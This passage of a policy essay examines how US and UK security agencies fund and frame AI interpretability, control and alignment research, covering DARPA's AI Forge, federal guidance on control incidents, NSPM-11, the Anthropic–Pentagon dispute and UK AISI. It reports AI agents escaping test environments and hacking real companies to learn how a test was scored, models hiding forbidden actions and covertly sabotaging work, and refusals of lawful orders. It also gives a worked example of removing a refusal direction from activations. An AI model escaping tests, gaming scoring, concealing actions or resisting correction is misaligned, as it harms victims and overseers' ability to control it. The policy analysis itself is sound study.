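A military user has more reasons to buy interpretability tools. If the planning model sends fuel to the wrong base, an analyst might find from its activations that it confused two bases with similar names. Diagnosing such mistakes is much closer to what DARPA's interpretability challenges describe.

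Neither customer has much reason to ask how a model acquired its goals, or whether a more capable successor would keep them. But DARPA's challenge on agents includes linking strange behaviour to "a specific training process or component". A team could study the origin of a model's goals as part of that work, provided it started from something that had gone wrong.

Interpretability therefore only partly qualifies as security against adversaries. But it can usually be funded without stretching the definition of an adversary, because assurance already covers most of what DARPA asks for.

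### The field's move towards practical tools

DARPA's preference for usable tools fits a change already under way in the companies. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its main project had been to understand neural networks completely by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

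One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that models have hacked real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigating such incidents often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

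None of this requires an outside attacker. Anthropic is worried about its own models, while a defence agency might buy the same tools because it is worried about a Chinese model or a misdirected fuel convoy. This helps the tools survive, but it does little for the older project of understanding models completely, which fewer people at Anthropic and DeepMind now work on.

Not everyone thinks that project was too ambitious. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons for lack of space. Those researchers believed that understanding a network required first separating the concepts with a second model. In InceptionV1, an old image model, people could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no extra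 data or size, they could make sense of 99 to 100% of them.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with trillions of parameters. The result is encouraging, but knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing why the whole network made a decision. If Cammarata is right, long-term research is a better investment than the companies' change of direction suggests, and a public funder could take it up cheaply while others are leaving.

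### Will defence money buy tools instead of understanding?

AI Forge doesn't look like that funder yet. Its projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration. Marge promised "fast-paced, 6-month venture cycles" as a remedy for slow government procurement, and DARPA plans to revise the list of challenges every six months. A study of how a model's goals develop might take five years, and the list would change about ten times in that period, so researchers would have reason to propose smaller projects.

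The second cycle's list gives this worry some support. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, interpretability now has two challenges instead of five, which are predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. The evaluation of AI scientists has moved to a fourth area called AI Assurance. The titles don't show exactly what DARPA will accept, so some of the other old challenges may survive within the new ones. But the question for the whole area is now whether operators can detect failures "early enough to act", which leaves less room for researchers who only want to understand how models work.

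DARPA, however, presents AI Forge as foundational research that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Its first causal challenge aims at a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior". Progress towards this ambitious goal would help everyone who studies alignment, because the open licences would let them use the results.

The claim about neglect is only partly right. Companies may well neglect military certification, or keeping an agent from mixing files of different secrecy levels, but they don't neglect interpretability in general. Anthropic and DeepMind both have interpretability teams, and the translation method fits DARPA's challenge on automated explanations closely enough that a university could have proposed it.

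The claim became more plausible in December, when Anthropic confirmed that it was giving less attention to complete understanding. But a 12-month award falls in the middle of Anthropic's 6-to-18-month range. AI Forge is therefore likely to add much more money to the kind of work the companies have moved towards than to the kind they have moved away from.

Blaming defence funding for the shift itself would be unfair, because DeepMind announced its change six months before DARPA approached universities, and Anthropic's reasons came from how its own models behaved. Short projects can also produce lasting knowledge, especially if a team wins several in a row. But DARPA could make its promise of foundational research more credible by offering a few three-year awards for the work on causes. At the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million a year, each would cost $4.5 million.

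## AI agents that act without instructions: the US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published advice on what companies should do when an AI agent breaks its operator's rules without being told to. AI Forge's control area covers much the same problem as a research subject. Two of the agencies, the NSA and CISA, mostly deal with foreign spies and hackers, but this advice is for cases where no spy or hacker is the cause. That is good evidence against the idea that the US government cares about AI safety only when there is an adversary, but much weaker evidence that it will pay for research on the problem.

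### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

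Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that models had left their test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes that summer, a range so wide that nobody seems to have had a reliable count.

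The government was discussing such incidents before July. NIST held a workshop on managing them on 14 May, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces the event to the AI Action Plan of 2025 and covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks and misuse. In July 2025, RAND's Somani and colleagues had called for emergency protocols for loss of control.

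In slides for the workshop, In-Q-Tel's Brennen (2026) presented an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. About 160 of them, or 95%, involved no attacker. This suggests that a government which prepared only for attacks would miss most of what goes wrong with AI. It doesn't show that attacks matter less, since companies that have been hacked may not report it, and the count included user error and discrimination along with more dangerous failures. The subject came up before the break-ins, though they probably made the agencies' work more urgent.

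### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one involving significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an agent's operator has set. Those limits can be implicit. If a company asks an agent to book flights, opening a bank account would go beyond the task even if the company never forbade it. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. For example, an agent might find the password to a payroll system, and an engineer might notice before it logs in.

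An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, even when the operator set the goal that led to it. If an engineer tells an agent to get the highest possible score on a test, and it breaks into another company to find the answers, the break-in is uninstructed because the engineer chose only the goal. As METR describes it, the Hugging Face attack fits this description. The example would be harder to classify if the engineer had told the agent to use any means necessary.

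An agent that obeys a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor is following an instruction in this sense, even if the person who planted the backdoor did so years earlier and doesn't know what the agent is doing now. But ordinary training can leave flaws that work much like planted backdoors. If such a flaw made an agent misbehave, the event could be a control incident, provided that nobody had planted the flaw or triggered it on purpose. Investigators would have to distinguish planted flaws from accidental ones, which TrojAI's researchers could not do reliably.

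An NSA press release (2026) described such behavior more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts that are "outside of the user's intent". Under this wording, an agent hijacked to steal a user's files would qualify, because the user did not intend the theft. An escape that affected nothing outside the developer's own systems might not qualify, although the joint guidance would include it. The guidance is the better source for what the three agencies agreed on. The NSA's wording is closer to how a network defender would see the problem, because defenders care more about what an agent did than about who told it to.

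### The difference from a cybersecurity incident

US law defines a cybersecurity incident by what happens to information or to a computer system. The event must jeopardise its confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or violate the law or certain policies on security and acceptable use. It is about the target, while the definition of a control incident is about the source. Here is how some events would probably fit the two definitions:

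| Event | Control incident | Cybersecurity incident |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company on its own initiative | Yes | Yes |
| An agent obeys a command hidden in an email and sends out customers' files | No | Yes |
| A company orders its agent to hack a rival | No | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |

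The last case is uncertain because the legal definition is broad. The agencies give unauthorised payments as an example of a control incident outside the cyber domain, but a payment that also broke the company's security policy could be a cyber incident as well.

The legal definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker, and incident response already included cases without one. This probably made it easier for the agencies to address rogue agents. CISA could advise companies on how to stop an AI system from damaging a network without first deciding whether the system can be an adversary.

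Companies could also abuse a definition based on instructions. A company that had ordered its agent to hack a rival would have a motive to call the attack a control incident, and it would hold most of the evidence about what it had told the agent. The agencies recommend collecting and keeping evidence, but following that advice is voluntary.

Governments could have the same problem with each other. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, China would want to know whether anyone had ordered the break-in. A shared definition would help the two governments discuss this, but it would give China little reason to believe the American answer.

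### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, shortly before the agencies published their guidance, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentioned protections against unintended system access, the part of the accord closest to what had happened at Hugging Face.

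Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. The companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents.

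On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead in AI, and to protect Americans' interests. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

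### What changed in law, money and staff

Neither the accord nor the guidance created a legal duty. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into laws over time. The order on vocabulary that Trump signed the same day as the accord does bind federal agencies and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

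The state of California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The October guidance could matter more in future cases like this, because a court may more readily find a company careless if the company ignored written advice from three federal agencies.

There is little sign of new money. The agencies can recommend better controls, but they can't use a guidance document to fund the research that would produce them. In November the US testing centre, one of the guidance's three authors, still had an allocation of $10 million a year, and OpenAI had joined those asking policymakers to give the centre more. News accounts of the Force's launch named its members but not its budget. Under the accord, the companies are asked to do the work, so they would presumably pay for it.

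The staffing changes were mostly plans and new duties for people who already had jobs. Every Force member named in those accounts held another senior post. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord. By November, the White House said that he had formally established the Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks, according to ABC News. That report could lead to a research programme, but commissioning it is a small commitment.

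### Does AI control pass the adversary test?

Under the guidance, an event caused by an adversary does not count as an AI control incident. A funder who cares only about hostile people and states therefore has no reason to pay for research on control incidents.

That funder would still pay for some of the same protections against thieves and hijackers. But once a hijacker is gone, the funder would no longer care whether the agent stays within its limits.

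AI control entered policy anyway, mainly because an uninstructed agent can do what a hacker does. A company that finds an intruder in its network has to stop it before anyone knows whether a criminal sent it or a test went wrong, since the two look much the same to the victim during the break-in. On 3 December, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* on separate CISA guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure facing AI-driven attacks.

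Trump's executive order of 2 June set a policy of hardening computer systems against "external threats" and protecting American technology from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). Four and a half months later, three agencies told developers to prepare for harm from their own agents.

Some of this work is also necessary for ordinary security testing. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, noted that the guidance is especially relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The US testing centre often uses such versions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a hacking test. A funder who cares only about adversaries would therefore pay to keep these tests contained, since a hacking test that attacks a real company defeats its own purpose. This justifies funding part of AI control, but only for containing models during tests.

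The need for assurance supports a wider version. The NSA recommends the guidance particularly to defence contractors and people protecting national security systems. Both groups need their agents to act only within their orders, even when no enemy has tampered with them.

The resemblance to hacking is also a limitation. The NSA's three examples of harm are unsanctioned network activity, the removal of sensitive data and the compromise of computer systems, all of which a security team would recognise. The joint definition is broader, but the agencies built their advice on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. It is much less clear what they would do about an agent that stays inside its permitted systems and deliberately does poor work. That agent might be undermining human oversight, which the definition covers, but its behaviour wouldn't look like hacking.

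### Is voluntary guidance support for research?

The guidance supports research in a limited way, by giving companies reasons to want it. In effect, the agencies are relying on research that someone else will have to fund. The ten practices range from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting. The agencies say they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and they leave severity scoring and the use of AI to test the defences of critical systems partly to future work.

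One example is the use of AI systems to supervise other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies had come to rely on this almost entirely in their tests because there is too much data for people to review. The agencies warn against relying on it alone. Whether one AI system can be trusted to supervise another is a central question in control research, and a warning from the NSA could help a researcher get a grant to study it, though the money would have to come from another source.

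The shared definition may be more useful to researchers than any single practice. If companies counted incidents and near-misses the same way, researchers could find out whether there had been 200 escapes in a summer or 2,000, and whether newer models were better or worse. Near-misses would be especially valuable because they can reveal a problem before it hurts anyone.

This depends on companies reporting what they find. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a continuing exchange of safety information from formal notification of a government body. The October guidance recommends notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but a company with embarrassing findings can choose to do neither. The resulting figures might then reflect companies' honesty more than the safety of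 their models.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This seems a fair criticism of its scope, since the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies do advise these organisations to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outside reports, but the advice is voluntary, so a company in Hugging Face's position still depends on the developer to follow it.

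New money is most likely to come from the recommendation to hire independent auditors, which also appears in the accord. If five companies each spent $4 million a year on auditing their controls, the total would be twice the testing centre's allocation. Some of that money could pay for good research, particularly if auditors developed new ways to test whether controls work.

Critics already think that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on METR, Redwood Research and other small research organisations, and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms instead. Those firms have much more experience of protecting networks and finding their weaknesses. But they may know less about how an AI agent behaves when it can pursue a goal by getting around its instructions. If AI companies hired only conventional security firms, the audits could greatly improve their defences but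 fund very little control research. The results would also belong mainly to the AI companies, unless they let the auditors publish them.

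## Making models obey: steerability and the US military memorandum

AI companies can ignore the October guidance, but a company that wants to sell to the US military has to accept the military's terms. President Trump set many of those terms in NSPM-11, a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026. It requires agencies to adopt AI systems that people can steer and correct. This requirement is probably alignment researchers' best argument for defence money, but the systems also have to serve the chain of command. Three months before the memorandum, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company insisted on its own limits.

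### What the memorandum requires

The assurance pillar requires every AI system an agency adopts to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defined each term, and all four overlap with ideas in alignment research.

| Term | Definition in the memorandum, paraphrased | Closest idea in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Predictable behaviour |
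| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, even outside intended operating conditions | Good behaviour in situations unlike the training data |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Giving a system the intended goals |
| Controllability | People can monitor what it does and correct it as needed | AI control, and corrigibility (accepting correction) |

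None of these definitions requires an adversary. Even robustness is broader here than in DARPA's challenges, since either a sandstorm or an enemy can take a system outside its intended conditions.

Section 5(d) directs agencies to prioritise research on technologies that enable all four, "in fulfillment of mission requirements, including constitutional protections". A team that builds monitors for AI agents could cite this sentence in a grant application without mentioning espionage. Section 5(f) gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems, some of which may be classified.

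The memorandum provides no money for any of this, but the military's buying power may matter more. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, about ten times the US testing centre's allocation for the same period. That money was for using AI, not for research. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. If it made steerability a condition of such agreements, companies would have a reason to pay for the research themselves.

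### How engineers steer a model

Developers mostly steer a model by training it or giving it written instructions. Another method, activation steering, changes the values a model computes internally as it runs, and may be the closest match to "internal behavior" in the memorandum's definition.

Suppose a bomb disposal team's model keeps refusing legitimate questions about explosives. Engineers compare its activations on requests that it refuses and on similar ones that it answers, and find a direction associated with refusal in the same way that a linear probe finds one for a backdoor. They scale this direction to length 1, call it r, and remove the part of each activation h that lies along it:

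h′ = h − (h · r) r

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, with h = (0.9, 0.1, −0.6) and r = (0.6, 0, −0.8). Then h · r is 1.02, and the new activation is about (0.29, 0.10, 0.22), which has no component in the refusal direction.

This can change more than the intended behaviour. If the model represents all its refusals in much the same way, it might also stop refusing a soldier who wants to blow up a market. Section 5(d) gives agencies good reason to fund research on changing one behaviour without disturbing the others, and AI Forge's control area also includes work on steering.

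### How steerability differs from alignment

A steerable system only has to pursue the objectives someone gives it. Suppose an officer tells a planning model to get fuel to a northern base by dawn, and the model takes the fuel from a field hospital's generators. It has achieved the stated objective in a way the officer didn't want. Alignment researchers would call this a failure, but under the memorandum it would probably count as one only if someone had included the hospital in the requirements.

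Steerability also describes how easily a model can be directed, not how it ends up behaving. A model that anyone, including a thief, can push in any direction is very steerable. Controllability, by contrast, depends on monitoring, so a model that behaved well only when it detected a monitor could seem controllable for years.

The memorandum differs most from alignment research in whose intentions matter. Alignment research usually refers to developers and users together, as if they agreed. The memorandum puts military and intelligence officials in charge and requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or block a system that soldiers depend on. It also bars anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

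No army wants its planning software to stop mid-battle because the supplier objects to the war, but the rule also limits repairs. If a developer discovered that a model in military use was quietly sabotaging its work, the developer would need approval before changing the model. The agency would therefore need staff who could judge the problem quickly, which is another reason for it to fund research on monitoring and correction.

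Section 3(b) enforces this by requiring agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or see how the military used the model.

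In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the same two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The argument about weapons was an assurance argument of the kind the memorandum later endorsed, in which a supplier warns its customer that a product isn't reliable enough for a particular job. The argument about surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But it also rested on a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and a defence ministry is unlikely to want such judgements from a supplier.

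In his AI strategy of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". On 24 February, he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that compels companies treated as essential to national security to supply their products.

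Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract that morning and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

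The "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws to apply it.

In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against the measures before her court. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

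In the other case, however, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it because, since 2018, the court had reversed three major rulings that had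 favoured the executive.

Meanwhile the designation stayed in force, and the military was moving away from Anthropic anyway. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it.

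### When alignment training counts as manipulation

The two courts disagreed mainly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in the California case refers to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The district court found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. The company had no way to change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

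The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote switch. The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever.

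This reasoning is awkward for alignment research, because shaping a model's behaviour in training is most of what an alignment team does. Every other developer does it too, so the ruling's logic extends beyond Anthropic. In its petition, the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court held only that the Pentagon could treat such training as a risk in this case, not that all such training is unlawful or risky. But the ruling gives a developer whose model has strong values a reason not to disclose them.

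The government's own argument also supports some alignment research. Its lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them properly, Fortune (2026) reported. They feared that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivery. Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon's tests before deployment would miss this. If the tests would miss it, the government should pay for better interpretability tools and use them on American models as well as Chinese ones.

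### A model that refuses a lawful order

The real dispute was about contract terms. It would have been harder if Anthropic had trained the limits into the model.

Suppose an intelligence officer orders a model to build a profile of every resident of an American city, using location records and other data that companies sell. Government lawyers have approved the order. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, so it says that it won't help and does nothing else.

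The government would probably call the refusal a fault, since the model has not performed as required. If the developer had deliberately trained the model to refuse, the government would also call it interference. Even rare refusals matter in long tasks. If a model refuses 0.5% of lawful instructions at random, a job with 50 instructions has about a 22% chance of at least one refusal. Officials could add that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that the memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties.

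However, the memorandum also requires systems to operate lawfully, and it defines the chain of command by its pursuit of "a lawful objective". A model that refused a clearly illegal order would arguably be working as required. But the model would have to judge what is legal, and the memorandum leaves such judgements to people.

Anthropic would probably defend the refusal if it had told the customer in advance. The Pentagon could then buy a different model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Judge Karen Henderson took a similar view of the contract terms in her dissent from the September ruling. She wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

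But Anthropic treats some refusals as problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

**Civil liberties groups** would object to the order more than to the refusal. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were among those that filed briefs supporting Anthropic. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, criticised NSPM-11 for replacing a Biden-era policy whose framework banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. It also pointed out that the new text refers to the rights of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover noncitizens in the United States too. These groups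 might welcome the model's refusal, but it would be a poor substitute for a law, because the developer could remove it in the next version and the officer could switch to a competitor's model.

The usual definition of alignment doesn't settle whether a model that refuses is aligned, because the developer and the customer intend different things. The answer should depend on what each of them knew. If the developer disclosed the refusal and the customer accepted it, the model is aligned, because it is doing what both agreed to. If neither wanted the refusal, as with the disease agency, it is a fault. If the developer hid it, the refusal is a backdoor, and the government would have a strong case for calling it interference, however good the developer's motives were.

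None of the three would defend a model that pretended to obey and secretly left out half the residents. Such sabotage leaves everyone with false information and, unlike an open refusal, gives the officer no chance to appeal to someone.

### Training a model to hold values of its own

A developer can train values into a model by writing principles in ordinary language, having a model criticise draft answers against them, and training it towards the better answers. The developer hopes the model will then act well in situations that nobody listed. A model with no values beyond obedience would depend on its instructions, which can leave out something important, as they did when the officer in the fuel example forgot to mention the hospital.

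There is also a political argument for such values. Anyone who wants to abuse an army has always needed many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. A fully obedient AI system would remove that check. In January, Amodei warned of a related danger, "AI-enabled totalitarianism," and called for hard limits on how democracies use the technology.

On the other hand, the values might be wrong, or the model might apply good values badly. It is good for a model to refuse to fire on an ambulance, but it might mistake a disguised rocket launcher for one. Giving a few companies a veto over every army that buys their products would also concentrate power, even if those companies meant well.

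Many alignment researchers want a model that might refuse an order but would never resist correction. Such a model would decline to build the profiles, but wouldn't lie, hide files or try to stop engineers from retraining it. This keeps most of the benefit of having values while still letting people fix mistakes. But a developer would have to check that training a model to refuse users doesn't also teach it to resist engineers.

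Values training partly passes the adversary test. A funder that cares only about hostile people would pay for a public model that refuses to help build a biological weapon, however cleverly a terrorist asks. In June, officials took a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 seriously enough to cut off foreign users. But such a funder would have no reason to pay for a model that refuses its own requests.

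### Which work assurance supports

The need for assurance gives the military a good reason to fund research on following instructions, including unstated ones like leaving the hospital its fuel. It is also a reason to fund work on predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions, monitoring it, and correcting or replacing it when something goes wrong. These areas cover a large part of alignment research. Much of it would be as useful to a civilian hospital as to an army, if the agencies publish the results.

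Some refusals qualify too. A military model should refuse a clerk who asks for secret files without permission, whatever reasons the clerk gives. The model's rule against this is a value that the clerk's superiors can override but the clerk can't.

Assurance doesn't support values that the chain of command can't override. A researcher studying how a model could keep such values under pressure from its lawful owner would have trouble getting money under section 5(d), and a company that used the results in a military product would risk its contracts. Companies can still pay for that work themselves and use it in the models they sell to other customers. Anthropic already sold the government a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer of the safeguards in its commercial model.

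## The UK institute: alignment research under a security name

An alignment researcher whose work didn't suit the US chain of command could still have applied to the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. That July, five months after dropping "Safety" from its name, the institute launched a fund for alignment research that later reached £27 million. Of the three winning projects it has described in some detail, two would fail the adversary test and the third would pass only in part. The institute could back them because it treats loss of control as a security risk even when no hostile person is behind it.

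### What the new name changed

The one clear cut in Kyle's February 2025 letter to Parliament was that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. He also added a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any source.

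The letter mentions the institute's work with Ministry of Defence scientists, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. But Kyle described most of this work as continuing, so it is weak evidence that the new name brought the institute closer to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

Alignment research became more prominent at the institute after the renaming. In March the institute was hiring for its control and alignment teams. Its May research agenda put more emphasis on both subjects, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*. The agenda also kept some topics that have little to do with adversaries, such as AI's influence on people's opinions. In April 2026 the institute published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

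### Loss of control as a security risk

The AI Security Institute classed loss of control as a security risk within weeks of its renaming. Its March 2025 post *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists misuse by "adversarial actors" and developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the security risks the institute wants to reduce.

The AI Security Institute's alignment team has a narrower remit, which doesn't mention adversaries. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute says the team studies systems that could cause egregious harm while acting autonomously and outside human control. The team believes no known technical safeguard will remain reliable once AI exceeds human-level general ability.

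The team starts by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The researchers then look for steps that nobody can yet support and try to turn each into a problem that specialists in an existing field could work on. Suppose a developer argues that its coding agent can't sabotage a product because a second model checks every change. The weak step is the assumption that the checker will detect sabotage by a more capable agent. A theoretical computer scientist could study when a weak checker can detect a stronger system's false claims, without knowing much about any particular AI product.

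The institute also does a kind of testing that the public American programme lacks. According to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, one of the three groups in its Red Team looks for misalignment in leading models, including deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's goals. In late April 2026, UK AISI published an update on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, three days after publishing work on how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour. These are propensity evaluations, and they apply whether or not the model is Chinese.

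The rest of the government has started to use the word "security" in the same way. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control. Britain was considering one set of rules for both control incidents and cybersecurity incidents, while the American guidance published four days later distinguishes between them.

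That was only a plan to look at the question. When the prime minister's office summarised the bill on 30 November, it mentioned cyberattacks, data centres, fines and an amendment about government services, but not loss of control.

### The institute's budget

In 2025, the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the next four, or £240 million in total (DSIT, 2025). The stated purpose was to maintain current operations, but annual funding would fall by 9% in cash terms. If prices rose by 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26.

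The outlook improved in October 2026, when the Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute, equal to half the funding in its four-year plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money. If the institute spread it over the three financial years to March 2030, it would have about £100 million a year in total.

The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards, and didn't mention alignment. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence schemes. A funder concerned only with adversaries would have paid for most of that.

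### The Alignment Project

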